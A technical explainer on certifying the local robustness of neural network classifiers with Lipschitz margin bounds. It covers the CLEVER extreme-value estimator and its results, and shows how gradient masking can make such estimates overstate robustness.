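# Estimating the local robustness of classifiers with Lipschitz bounds, and where gradient-based measures fail

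## How a bound on the rate of change gives a safe radius

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the object in a photograph. In a deep classifier, a neural network computes a score (or logit) for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax preserves the order of the scores and so cannot change the label, which is why the robustness calculations here use the scores directly.

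In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make a deep image classifier give a wrong label, and named the altered images adversarial examples. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the same weakness in support vector machines and neural networks. They also point out that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still misclassify an input very close to one it classifies correctly. Local robustness concerns how far a given input is from the nearest input with a different label.

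### The true radius, from above and from below

The distance between an input and its perturbed version is the norm, or size, of the perturbation δ (the list of changes to the input's coordinates). The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 allows every pixel of an image to change by up to 0.01 at once. The ball of radius R around x0 is the set of inputs within distance R of x0. In two dimensions it is a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

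The true radius at x0 is the distance, in a stated norm, from x0 to the nearest input with a different label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call it the minimum adversarial distortion in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible for a deep network, so researchers bound it from above and below.

An attack is a search for a nearby input with a different label. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the true radius, which is the distance to the nearest such input, is at most 0.3. If it finds none, we learn almost nothing about the true radius, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a radius together with a proof that no input within it has a different label, so the true radius is at least that large. Certifying is much harder than attacking because the proof has to cover every point in the ball, not just find one.

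Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool without there being a practical way to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even though the certified radii may be tiny. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. If the classifier is wrong at x0, a certificate guarantees the same wrong label throughout the ball. The usual summary figure for a whole model is therefore certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a stated radius.

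### Margins, gradients and Lipschitz constants

Write f_c for the score of the winning class c at x0 and f_j for the score of a rival class j. The margin is the difference

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x).

The margin of class c over every rival is positive at x0, and the label stays c as long as each margin stays positive. If the smallest margin is 1 and no margin can fall by more than 2 per unit of distance, none can reach zero in less than half a unit. The next step is to define this limit on the rate of fall precisely.

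The gradient ∇g(x) lists the slope of g at x along each coordinate. A small step δ changes g by about ⟨∇g(x), δ⟩, the sum of each slope times the step in that coordinate. The largest possible drop in the margin depends on the norm that limits the step. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst step points directly against the gradient, and the margin falls by about the step's length times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every coordinate can move by the full allowance in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the margin falls by about the allowance times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. In both cases, the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm that limits the step. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) defines the dual norm of a vector z as the largest value of ⟨y, z⟩ over all y of norm at most 1.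 The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 is its own dual and ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1.

A Lipschitz constant bounds the rate of change between any two points, however far apart. For the margin it is the smallest L such that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y under consideration. If x and y range over all inputs, L is the global Lipschitz constant; if they range only over a ball around x0, it is the local one. For a smooth function the local constant equals the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches in the ball. (The label itself jumps at a boundary between classes and has no Lipschitz constant. The phrase "a Lipschitz classifier" always refers to the scores.)

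### The theorem and its proof

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned these ingredients into a certificate for individual inputs. Fix a radius R and let L be the largest dual norm of ∇g over the ball of radius R around x0. Then class j cannot overtake class c within a distance of

min( g(x0)/L , R ).

The proof is short. Take any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R and walk from x0 to x0 + δ in a straight line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the margin at the far end is the margin at the start plus the slopes collected on the way:

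g(x0 + δ) = g(x0) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g(x0 + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

Hölder's inequality limits each term in the integral: its absolute value is at most the dual norm of the gradient at that point times ‖δ‖. A ball contains the whole straight line between its centre and any of its points, so the path never leaves the region over which L was the maximum, and every gradient on it has dual norm at most L. Hence

g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − L‖δ‖,

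and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < g(x0)/L. At exactly that distance the two scores may tie; inside it they cannot.

This radius applies to only one rival class. An adversarial example may land in any other class, so the certified radius for the label is the smallest of the radii over all rivals j, each computed from its own margin and its own L. The class with the second-highest score may not give the smallest radius, because the score of a class further behind can gain on the label's score faster.

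The safe radius is capped at R because L bounds the slope only inside the ball of radius R. Outside the ball the margin may drop far more steeply, so even if g(x0)/L is larger than R, it does not guarantee safety beyond R. Increasing R loosens the cap, but it may also raise L and cannot lower it, because the maximum is then taken over more points. The full theorem takes the largest safe radius obtained over all R.

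Weng and colleagues derive the same bound more directly, starting from the Lipschitz inequality instead of the integral. They also illustrate it with a plot of the margin along a line through x0. The curve has to stay inside a double cone with its tip at height g(x0) and edges of slope +L and −L. The lower edge meets zero at distance g(x0)/L from x0.

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so R can be arbitrarily large and the certificate equals the true radius. A small Lipschitz constant alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying all scores by ten increases both L and the margin tenfold without changing any labels, so only their ratio is meaningful as a distance.

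### Networks with kinks

Hein and Andriushchenko assumed scores with continuous gradients and worked out explicit bounds for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. Many deep classifiers, however, use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and so has no gradient there. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, with kinks along the borders between them.

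Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. They replaced the gradient norm with the largest one-sided directional derivative, which is the slope just after leaving a point in a given direction and exists even at a kink. Along a straight line between two points, the margin's slope changes abruptly at only finitely many places, because a finite network has finitely many on-off patterns of its ReLUs. The ordinary argument applies on each stretch between these places, so the margin changes there by at most L times the stretch's length. Adding up the stretches gives the same inequality as before, so the certificate is unchanged.

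The maximum can be computed without the kinks. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the local constant equals the largest norm over the generalized Jacobian, which at a kink consists of all weighted averages of the gradients in the adjoining regions. An average cannot have a larger norm than the largest gradient in it, so, as *LipBaB* (2021) notes, the points with an ordinary gradient are enough. Software can still return the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch, a common neural network library, sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also show that the weights that allow this error form a set of measure zero.

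### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes. Class A always scores 2. Class B scores

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

All figures for this toy network were calculated directly, not taken from a paper. At the input (0.5, 0), both ReLUs are active and each contributes 0.5, so B scores 1, the label is A and the margin is 1.

The true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. If each coordinate changes by at most ε and both ReLUs are on, x2 cancels and B's score is 2·x1, which is at most 1 + 2ε. If only one ReLU is on, B's score is x1 + |x2|, which is at most 0.5 + 2ε, and if both are off, it is 0. B's score therefore stays below 2 as long as ε is below 0.5. It equals A's score at (1, 0) and exceeds it just to the right of that point. The true ℓ2 radius is also 0.5. It is at least 0.5 because the ℓ2 disc lies inside the ℓ∞ square of the same radius, and at most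 0.5 because (1, 0) is at ℓ2 distance 0.5.

The gradient of the margin is (−2, 0) where both ReLUs are on, including at the input. It is (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) where only one is on, and zero where both are off. The ℓ2 norms of these gradients are 2, √2 and 0, so L = 2 for every ball around the input, and the certificate is 1/2 = 0.5 for any R of at least 0.5. For ℓ∞ distance, the matching ℓ1 norms are 2, 2 and 0, which give the same result. The certificate is exact here because the margin falls at the maximum rate of 2 all the way to (1, 0).

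The certificate is not always this tight. At the input (−1, 0), both ReLUs are off, B scores 0 and the margin is 2. The gradient is zero throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, so L = 0 and the ratio g(x0)/L is infinite, although B overtakes A just past (1, 0), at a distance of 2. The certificate is valid only because it is capped at the ball's radius, 0.5. Larger balls give larger certificates until they reach the region where both ReLUs are on, where L is 2 and the ratio is 1. No choice of R gives a certificate above 1, half the true ℓ2 radius, because the proof applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, while the margin is flat for the first half of it. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, a family of models designed to avoid this loss by making the ℓ2 norm of the gradient exactly 1, so that the certificate equals the distance to the boundary.

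### One constant for all the scores

Bounding each margin separately means a separate L for each pair of classes. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use a single constant for the whole vector of scores F instead, with ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ in ℓ2. A perturbation δ then moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. The worst way to spend that movement is to lower the winner and raise one rival by equal amounts, L‖δ‖/√2 each, which shrinks the margin by √2·L‖δ‖. So the label is safe within

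margin / (√2·L),

where the margin is now the lead over the strongest rival. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the version for other norms, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2 when the same ℓp norm applies to inputs and scores. The factor is 2 for ℓ∞.

In the example network, A's score is constant and B's changes at a rate of up to 2, so the joint ℓ2 constant is also 2. At (0.5, 0), the joint certificate is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, while the separate bound gives 0.5. The joint certificate is smaller because its factor of √2 allows for A's score falling while B's rises, which cannot happen here.

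The joint bound can lose much more when scores move together. Adding 10·x1 to both scores of the example changes no labels and leaves the margin function the same, so the separate bound still gives 0.5. However, the joint constant rises to √(10² + 12²), about 15.6, and the joint certificate drops to about 0.045. A joint constant also has to cover the class whose score changes fastest, even if that class cannot win near x0. With exact constants over the same ball, the joint bound can equal the separate one but never exceed it.

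People still use the global joint constant because, once it is known, each new certificate takes only one run of the network. Tsuzuku and colleagues also offer a compromise, which they used in their experiments. They bound the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, then multiply that bound by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. In the example, this product is √2 × √2 = 2, which brings the certificate back to 0.5.

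### Where the slack comes from

A global Lipschitz constant is valid in every ball, so it also gives a certificate, with no cap on the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko argued against relying on it because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between classes, and the global constant would reflect only the sharp changes. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

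Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to explain the gap between certified radii and successful perturbations for a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median successful perturbation was 0.97. The computed upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant was 39.9 times their estimate of that constant, which was only 1.13 times the local constant. The perturbations that the DeepFool attack found were 1.82 times the radius implied by the local constant. After training designed to keep the constant small relative to the margin, the three factors were 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

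The split is rough because both "true" constants were the largest gradients found in a search, so they may be too low. Still, it suggests that in an ordinary network most of the loss came from calculating the constant crudely, and relatively little from using a global constant. Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of 8 does not contradict this, because their global figures were also computed bounds.

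Computing the local Lipschitz constant L exactly is intractable in general, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes, so for large networks researchers either estimate it from gradients at random points or prove an upper bound on it. Underestimating L can produce a radius larger than the true one, with adversarial examples inside it, whereas overestimating L shrinks the radius but leaves it valid. A method that never underestimates L is therefore sound.

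## Estimating the constant from sampled gradients

The cheapest estimate of L uses a single gradient, the one at the input itself. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of that gradient gives

g(x0) / ‖∇g(x0)‖,

the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at the steepest rate available at x0. The calculation needs one run of the network for the scores and one round of backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradients. The ratio equals the true radius for a linear classifier. For any other classifier it is a guess, and it can err in either direction.

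Direct calculations on the two-input network of the previous section show both errors. At (0, 0.5) the label is A, the margin is 1.5 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so the ℓ2 ratio is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The true radius is 1, because the second ReLU switches on on the way to (1, 0.5) and makes the margin fall faster. At (2, 1.5), where the label is B, the ratio is 1 but the true radius is about 1.12.

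### The CLEVER procedure

Weng and colleagues proposed sampling gradients from the whole ball. Their score is called CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. The word "cross" refers to the margin, whose Lipschitz constant involves the scores of two classes. For an input x0 with label c and one rival class j, the steps are:

1. Choose a norm and a radius R, and compute the margin g(x0).
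2. Draw N_s points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around x0.
3. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point by backpropagation, and take its dual norm.
4. Keep the largest of these N_s norms and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N_b batches, and so N_b maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, and use its right end-point (the largest value it allows) as the estimate of L.
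7. Report min( g(x0)/L , R ).

The result is a targeted score, which applies only to a change of label from c to j. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all classes other than c.

Fitting a distribution is an attempt to extrapolate beyond the largest gradient norm in the whole sample. Using that largest norm as L would be simpler, but it can never exceed the true constant and may be below it by an unknown amount. The experiments used images with 784 coordinates for MNIST (handwritten digits), 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 150,528 for ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), so no practical sample can cover the ball.

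### Why a reverse Weibull distribution

Suppose the gradient norms at the random points are independent draws with cumulative distribution F. The largest of n draws then has the distribution Fⁿ. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the shape of Fⁿ when n is large. If shifting and rescaling the maximum, by amounts that depend on n, makes its distribution settle on a limit that is more than a single point, that limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. The first two have no upper end. The reverse Weibull distribution has one, at w:

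G(y) = exp( −((w − y)/s)^k ) for y < w, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ w,

where s sets the scale and k the shape.

Weng and colleagues reason that the limit distribution must have a finite upper end because the gradient norm in the ball is bounded, and that this end is the local Lipschitz constant L. The upper end of F itself does equal L, because uniform sampling can hit any region of the ball with positive volume, and some such regions have gradient norms arbitrarily close to L.

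The rest of the argument is less secure, because a bounded quantity can also have a Gumbel limit if its values become rare fast enough near its upper bound L, as they do when F(y) = 1 − exp(−1/(L − y)) just below L. There may also be no such limit. In an appendix, Weng and colleagues show that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values, at most one for each linear region. With U hidden units and d inputs, there are at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) regions, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. A large enough batch from such a network almost always contains the largest value, so almost all the batch maxima are equal and the theorem doesn't apply.

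The two-input network is an extreme case, with four regions and only three different gradient norms. In the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, 0), the steepest region fills about 82% of the area, so almost every batch of more than a few samples would have a maximum of exactly 2. That estimate would be correct, but the maxima would have too little spread to fit a distribution to. Large networks have so many regions that their gradient norms can look continuous, and for them the choice of distribution has to be justified by how well it fits.

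Weng and colleagues checked whether the sampled maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. At the 5% level, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 98% of examples on 10 of the 11 networks, and for 93.3% to 98.2% on the other. The test is lenient here because the distribution was fitted to the same maxima it checks. It also compares the curves where the maxima lie, whereas the score depends on an end-point beyond them.

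If a steep region is too small for any sample to hit, the sampled maxima don't reflect it and the CLEVER score can be too high, so the score does not certify robustness. Goodfellow's *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) constructs networks for which this happens. For the same reason, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classifies CLEVER as a statistical approximation of a lower bound and says it has a soundness problem.

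### Choosing the radius, the sample and the targets

Weng and colleagues used N_b = 500, N_s = 1,024 and R = 5 in all their experiments, which required 512,000 gradients per image and rival class. On one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch of 1,024 took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all ImageNet classifiers. All 500 batches would take roughly 24, 42 and 74 minutes, respectively, for each image and rival. An untargeted score for one image on ResNet-50, with 999 rivals, would take about 29 days.

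When Weng and colleagues varied the number of batches, N_b, from 50 to 500, the scores on the ImageNet networks changed little, and they concluded that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. An MNIST network with bounded ReLUs (ReLUs with a ceiling on their output) was an exception, and they recommended more samples for it. They advise starting with a small N_b and repeatedly doubling it to see whether the score changes. A stable score shows that the sampling noise is small, but the estimate of L can still be wrong, since all the batches may be missing the same steep region.

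To reduce computation when there are many rival classes, huanzhang12 suggests in *CLEVER*, the method's public code repository, using the runner-up class (the one the classifier ranks second) as a rough stand-in for all of them, because it is usually among the easiest to reach. In one example, a 50-layer ResNet classifies a photograph of a bustard. The ℓ2 CLEVER score is 0.132 for the runner-up class (ptarmigan), 0.612 for a random class (pay-phone) and 0.644 for the least likely class (chickadee). The CW attack, an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, reached the same three classes at distances of 0.160, 0.820 and 0.853.

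On average, the shortcut is less accurate than this example suggests. For a seven-layer convolutional network (CNN) on CIFAR, the mean CW distance was nearly the same for runner-up targets (0.188) and untargeted attacks (0.195), but the mean CLEVER score was 0.123 for runner-up targets and 0.072 for untargeted attacks. The comparison is only approximate because the two sets of images differed in size, but it suggests that the lowest score often belonged to a class other than the runner-up.

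Dimension makes R harder to choose, in addition to the trade-off between the cap and L described earlier. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows as r^d, so for an MNIST image only 0.99^784 of the points, or about one in 2,600, lie within 0.99r of the center. With R = 5, nearly all the sampled gradients therefore come from points about 5 units away from the image. The average ℓ2 scores on the three ImageNet networks were all below 0.7, so almost no samples fall in the part of the ball where the gradients matter for those scores. The mismatch is worse for ℓ∞, because a pixel value can change by at most 1, so most of a ball with R = 5 consists of inputs that are not valid images.

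Scores in different norms are also on different scales, so a higher score in one norm than in another is not evidence of greater robustness. For the bustard and its runner-up class, the ℓ1 score is 0.993, the ℓ2 score is 0.132 and the ℓ∞ score is 0.00062.

### Scores beside attack distances

Weng and colleagues checked whether the scores were plausible by comparing them with the distances at which attacks succeeded. An attack distance is an upper bound on the true radius, so a sensible estimate of a lower bound should be below it, preferably not far below. They tested four networks each on MNIST and CIFAR, and three on ImageNet. The targeted tests used 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR and 100 from ImageNet, with a random class, the least likely class and the runner-up as targets. The untargeted tests used 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR. They skipped misclassified images, and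 the attacks succeeded on all the others.

| Network | Target | Mean CLEVER score (ℓ2) | Mean CW distance (ℓ2) | Score ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN | untargeted | 0.721 | 1.500 | 0.48 |
| MNIST CNN, bounded ReLU | untargeted | 0.833 | 1.337 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR CNN | untargeted | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | random class | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.46 |
| MobileNet | random class | 0.439 | 0.603 | 0.73 |
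| Inception-v3 | random class | 0.466 | 0.595 | 0.78 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If the scores were certificates, the average true radius of the MNIST CNN on these images would lie between 0.721 and 1.500. They are not certificates, so only the upper bound is guaranteed. The gaps were wider in ℓ∞, where the untargeted score for the same network was 0.057, about a fifth of the 0.288 that the better of the two attacks achieved.

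Weng and colleagues read the small ℓ2 gaps as a sign that the CW attack is close to optimal. That inference is valid only if the score is a true lower bound, which it sometimes wasn't. On Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score exceeded the CW distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target. Of the 33 mean targeted ℓ2 scores, 5 were above the corresponding mean CW distance.

The table also gives reason to be careful when ranking models by score. Among the three ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 has the highest score and ResNet-50 the lowest, but their order by CW distance is reversed. Bounded ReLUs raised the MNIST CNN's score from 0.721 to 0.833, which Weng and colleagues took as a sign of greater resilience, but the attack found adversarial examples closer to the images than before. The slack in the score varies between models, and here it varied by more than the attack distances did.

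### Slopes between pairs of points

Wood and Zhang had already used extreme value theory to estimate Lipschitz constants in 1996, for functions of one variable. They sampled pairs of points, computed the slope |g(x) − g(y)| / ‖x − y‖ for each pair, and fitted a distribution to the largest slopes. Weng and colleagues applied this method to their MNIST and CIFAR networks and got radii far larger than the attack distances. For the MNIST CNN with random targets, the mean ℓ2 radius from slopes was 9.619 before capping at R = 5, while the CW attack distance was 2.005 and the CLEVER score was 1.227.

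For two nearby points, the slope is the component of the gradient along the line that joins them. In one dimension this is the whole gradient, but in high dimensions a randomly chosen line is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope is much smaller than the gradient's norm. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound on this effect: if u is a random unit vector in n dimensions and v is a fixed one, the probability that |⟨u, v⟩| is at least t is no more than 2·exp(−c·n·t²), where c is a constant.

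|⟨u, v⟩| is typically about 1/√n, so a typical slope understates the gradient norm by a factor of about 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR. Taking the largest of many slopes corrects part of this error, but far from all of it. In 784 dimensions, the chance that a random line lies within 60 degrees of the gradient is below 10⁻⁴⁰, so no fit to the observed slopes can be expected to reach the true maximum. Underestimating L by some factor overestimates the radius by the same factor. In the experiments, the uncapped radii from slopes were about 8 times the CLEVER scores for the MNIST CNN and 17 times for the CIFAR CNN, both with random targets.

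CLEVER avoids this problem because backpropagation returns the slope in every direction at once, so CLEVER only has to sample the points where it measures the gradient.

### Allowing for curvature

First-order CLEVER, the version described so far, estimates a bound that is loose when the margin starts out flat and steepens only gradually. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) derives a second-order version that uses the actual gradient at x0 and a bound on how fast that gradient can change. This version requires class scores with second derivatives, so it works for networks built with tanh, sigmoid or softplus functions but not for ReLU networks.

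Taylor's theorem gives, for some s between 0 and 1,

g(x0 + δ) = g(x0) + ⟨∇g(x0), δ⟩ + ½ δᵀH(x0 + sδ)δ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. Three numbers bound the right-hand side. Let γ be the margin g(x0), let b be the dual norm of the gradient at x0, and let a be the largest value over the ball of the Hessian's norm, which measures how strongly H can stretch a vector. (For an ℓ2 perturbation this is the spectral norm.) Hölder's inequality then gives

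g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½a‖δ‖².

The right-hand side stays positive until ‖δ‖ reaches the positive root of the quadratic, so the safe radius is

min( (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a , R ).

The printed theorem defines b with the norm of the perturbation, but its proof uses the dual norm, which is correct. The two norms are the same for ℓ2.

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the root by b + √(b² + 2aγ) gives 2γ/(b + √(b² + 2aγ)). When a is zero, this equals γ/b, the single-gradient ratio from the start of this section. Any positive a makes it smaller, so the second-order radius is the single-gradient ratio reduced to account for curvature.

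The function g(x) = 1 − x − x²/2 around x0 = 0 shows that the second-order formula can improve on the first-order one. The function reaches zero at √3 − 1, or about 0.732, so the single-gradient ratio of 1 is too large. Here a = b = γ = 1, and the second-order formula gives exactly √3 − 1 when R = 1. The first-order formula, with L = 1 + R, gives 0.5 when R = 1 and at most about 0.618 for any R.

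Both b and γ are easy to compute, but a is another unknown maximum over a ball. Weng and colleagues estimated it the same way as L, with random points and a fitted end-point. At each point they found the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The second-order score is therefore also a sampled estimate, and underestimating a makes it too high.

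They tested both versions in ℓ2 on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR with 72.6% validation accuracy, using 100 batches of 200 points for each.

| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | CW distance | Images where the second-order score was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |

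The second-order version did better for most images only against the runner-up class, where the margin is smallest. This fits the formula, because when γ is small the root is close to γ/b and the curvature term, which grows with the square of the distance, barely lowers the score. For more distant classes, a worst-case curvature taken over the whole ball can lower the score more than a worst-case slope does. If both scores were certificates, one could take the larger for each image. With sampled estimates, that choice also favours whichever score is overestimated more.

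### CLEVER in current tools and studies

CLEVER remains easy to run. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an open-source Python library that included the targeted and untargeted scores, and the library's current *art.metrics* documentation still lists them as clever_t and clever_u. The functions have no defaults for the radius, the norm (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞), the number of batches or the batch size, so users have to choose them. A score reported without these settings is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce.

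The library draws its batches from a pool of random points that is, by default, ten times the size of a batch. With batches of 1,024, the pool holds 10,240 points, so 500 batches reuse the same points many times, whereas the original procedure would draw 512,000 new ones. The batch maxima then no longer come from independent draws from the ball, and after a certain number of batches, adding more brings in no new gradients.

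The same library offers a cruder measure called loss sensitivity, the average ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the training loss at the test inputs. It doesn't include a margin, so it measures a slope and can't be read as a distance.

Luo and colleagues and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) both present CLEVER as the extreme-value approach to estimating a Lipschitz constant. But studies don't always use the name for the same quantity. Zhang and colleagues, who use CLEVER as a baseline for their own measure, take the score to be the gradient norm of the margin, which they approximate by its value at the input. A lower figure in their tables therefore indicates a more robust model, the reverse of the original score.

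On CIFAR-10 they report 2.93 for DenseNet121, 1.99 for ResNet18, 1.35 for the vision transformer ViT-B-16 and 1.11 for VGG16. The CW attack succeeded on 54.55%, 22.97%, 39.39% and 14.29% of inputs respectively. DenseNet121 is the most vulnerable and VGG16 the least by both measures, but ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 swap places. Using the gradient norm without the margin could cause this swap by itself, since a model with steeper scores may also have larger margins. Their version took about a quarter of the CW attack's running time on both networks they timed, but the original procedure computes half a million gradients per rival class, so these timings are little guide to its running time.

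*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) departs further from the original. It reports a CLEVER score for each class of network traffic, calculated as an average distance, and interprets a low value as a sign that the class's samples cluster tightly in feature space. The original score divides a margin by an estimated Lipschitz constant at one input, so the two scores can't be compared, even though both are called CLEVER and are attributed to the same paper.

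## Why gradient-based estimates can overstate robustness

Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, note that the largest sampled gradient norm cannot exceed L under any sampling scheme, provided the software returns valid gradients. CLEVER's fitted end-point may be higher, but it is estimated only from the sampled norms. Underestimating L raises the estimated radius above the lower bound g(x0)/L, which overstates robustness only if the estimate exceeds the true radius.

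### A staircase in front of the network

A model has gradient masking when its gradients are useless for finding nearby misclassified inputs, even though such inputs exist. The gradients may be close to zero, point the wrong way or be too noisy to follow. Designers sometimes add masking as a defence, and sometimes it arises by accident. Researchers already knew that masking can make attacks fail on models that are not robust. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow showed that CLEVER fails for the same reason.

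His example takes an ordinary, vulnerable network and rounds its input with the function

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. Each coordinate therefore moves up to a multiple of 1/c. With c = 255 this hardly affects the model, because ordinary digital images already store 256 levels per colour. But h is a staircase, flat everywhere except at its jumps. Backpropagation multiplies the network's gradient by the slope of h, which is zero at almost every point, so with probability 1 every sampled gradient is zero.

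Suppose this staircase comes before the two-input network from the first section, with the input (0.5, 0) and a sampling radius R of 1. The staircase rounds 0.5 up to 128/255, so class B scores 256/255 and the margin is 254/255, or about 0.996. The estimate of L is zero, so the score is capped at R = 1. The true radius is still 0.5, because the classes tie once x1 passes 254/255 and B wins as soon as x1 passes 1. The score is therefore twice the true radius, and this ratio grows with R. With R = 5, the value in the original CLEVER experiments, the ratio would be ten.

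A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem behind CLEVER doesn't cover this model. To make the theorem apply, Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. A random coordinate falls outside the ramps, where the slope is zero, with probability 1 − δ. As δ shrinks, the chance that a finite sample contains any nonzero gradient goes to zero.

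In the two-input network, the ramps raise the true Lipschitz constant to 2/δ. For δ = 10⁻⁹, the theorem gives a certificate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is valid but too small to be useful, since the true radius is still about 0.5. There is about a 99.9% chance that all 512,000 random points miss the ramps, in which case the score is 1, about twice the true radius. If a point does land on a ramp, the score usually drops to almost zero.

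For images the ramps have to be very narrow, because a single coordinate on a ramp can produce a nonzero gradient. Goodfellow's illustration uses δ = 1/5. By direct calculation, an input with 3,072 coordinates would then have about 614 on ramps at a typical sample point, each with a slope of 5, and the gradient would not be masked. For all 512,000 samples to miss the ramps, δ would have to be well below 1/(512,000 × 3,072), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A ramp that narrow fits between two neighbouring single-precision numbers, a common number format for neural networks, so in software it would be a jump again. The ramps matter mainly because they show that the estimate can fail even under an assumption of Lipschitz continuity, while in practice the threat is the plain staircase.

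### Saturated units, rounding and silent failure

Computed gradients can also vanish without a staircase. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) flattens towards 1 as z grows. In single precision, σ(18) rounds to exactly 1, so the usual slope formula, σ(1 − σ), gives zero. Goodfellow points out that a unit saturated in this way blocks the gradient as a staircase does. He cites Brendel and Bethge, who had already observed saturated sigmoids interfering with attack-based tests of defences.

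Goodfellow also objects more generally that a computer stores each number with finitely many bits, so any computed function that isn't constant changes in small jumps and has no Lipschitz constant. Strictly speaking, no model running on a computer meets CLEVER's conditions. This objection matters little in practice by itself, because backpropagation multiplies derivatives calculated from formulas instead of comparing outputs at neighbouring inputs. These derivatives stay accurate unless rounding turns one of them into zero, as it does for the saturated sigmoid.

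The more important problem in practice is that CLEVER has no step that detects lost gradients, so someone who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate is wrong. Goodfellow summarizes the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". This distinction is easy to lose. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* calls CLEVER an estimate, but it also says the targeted score is constructed so that no input closer than the score receives the target label, which is how a certified bound would be described.

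### The reply and the substitute gradient

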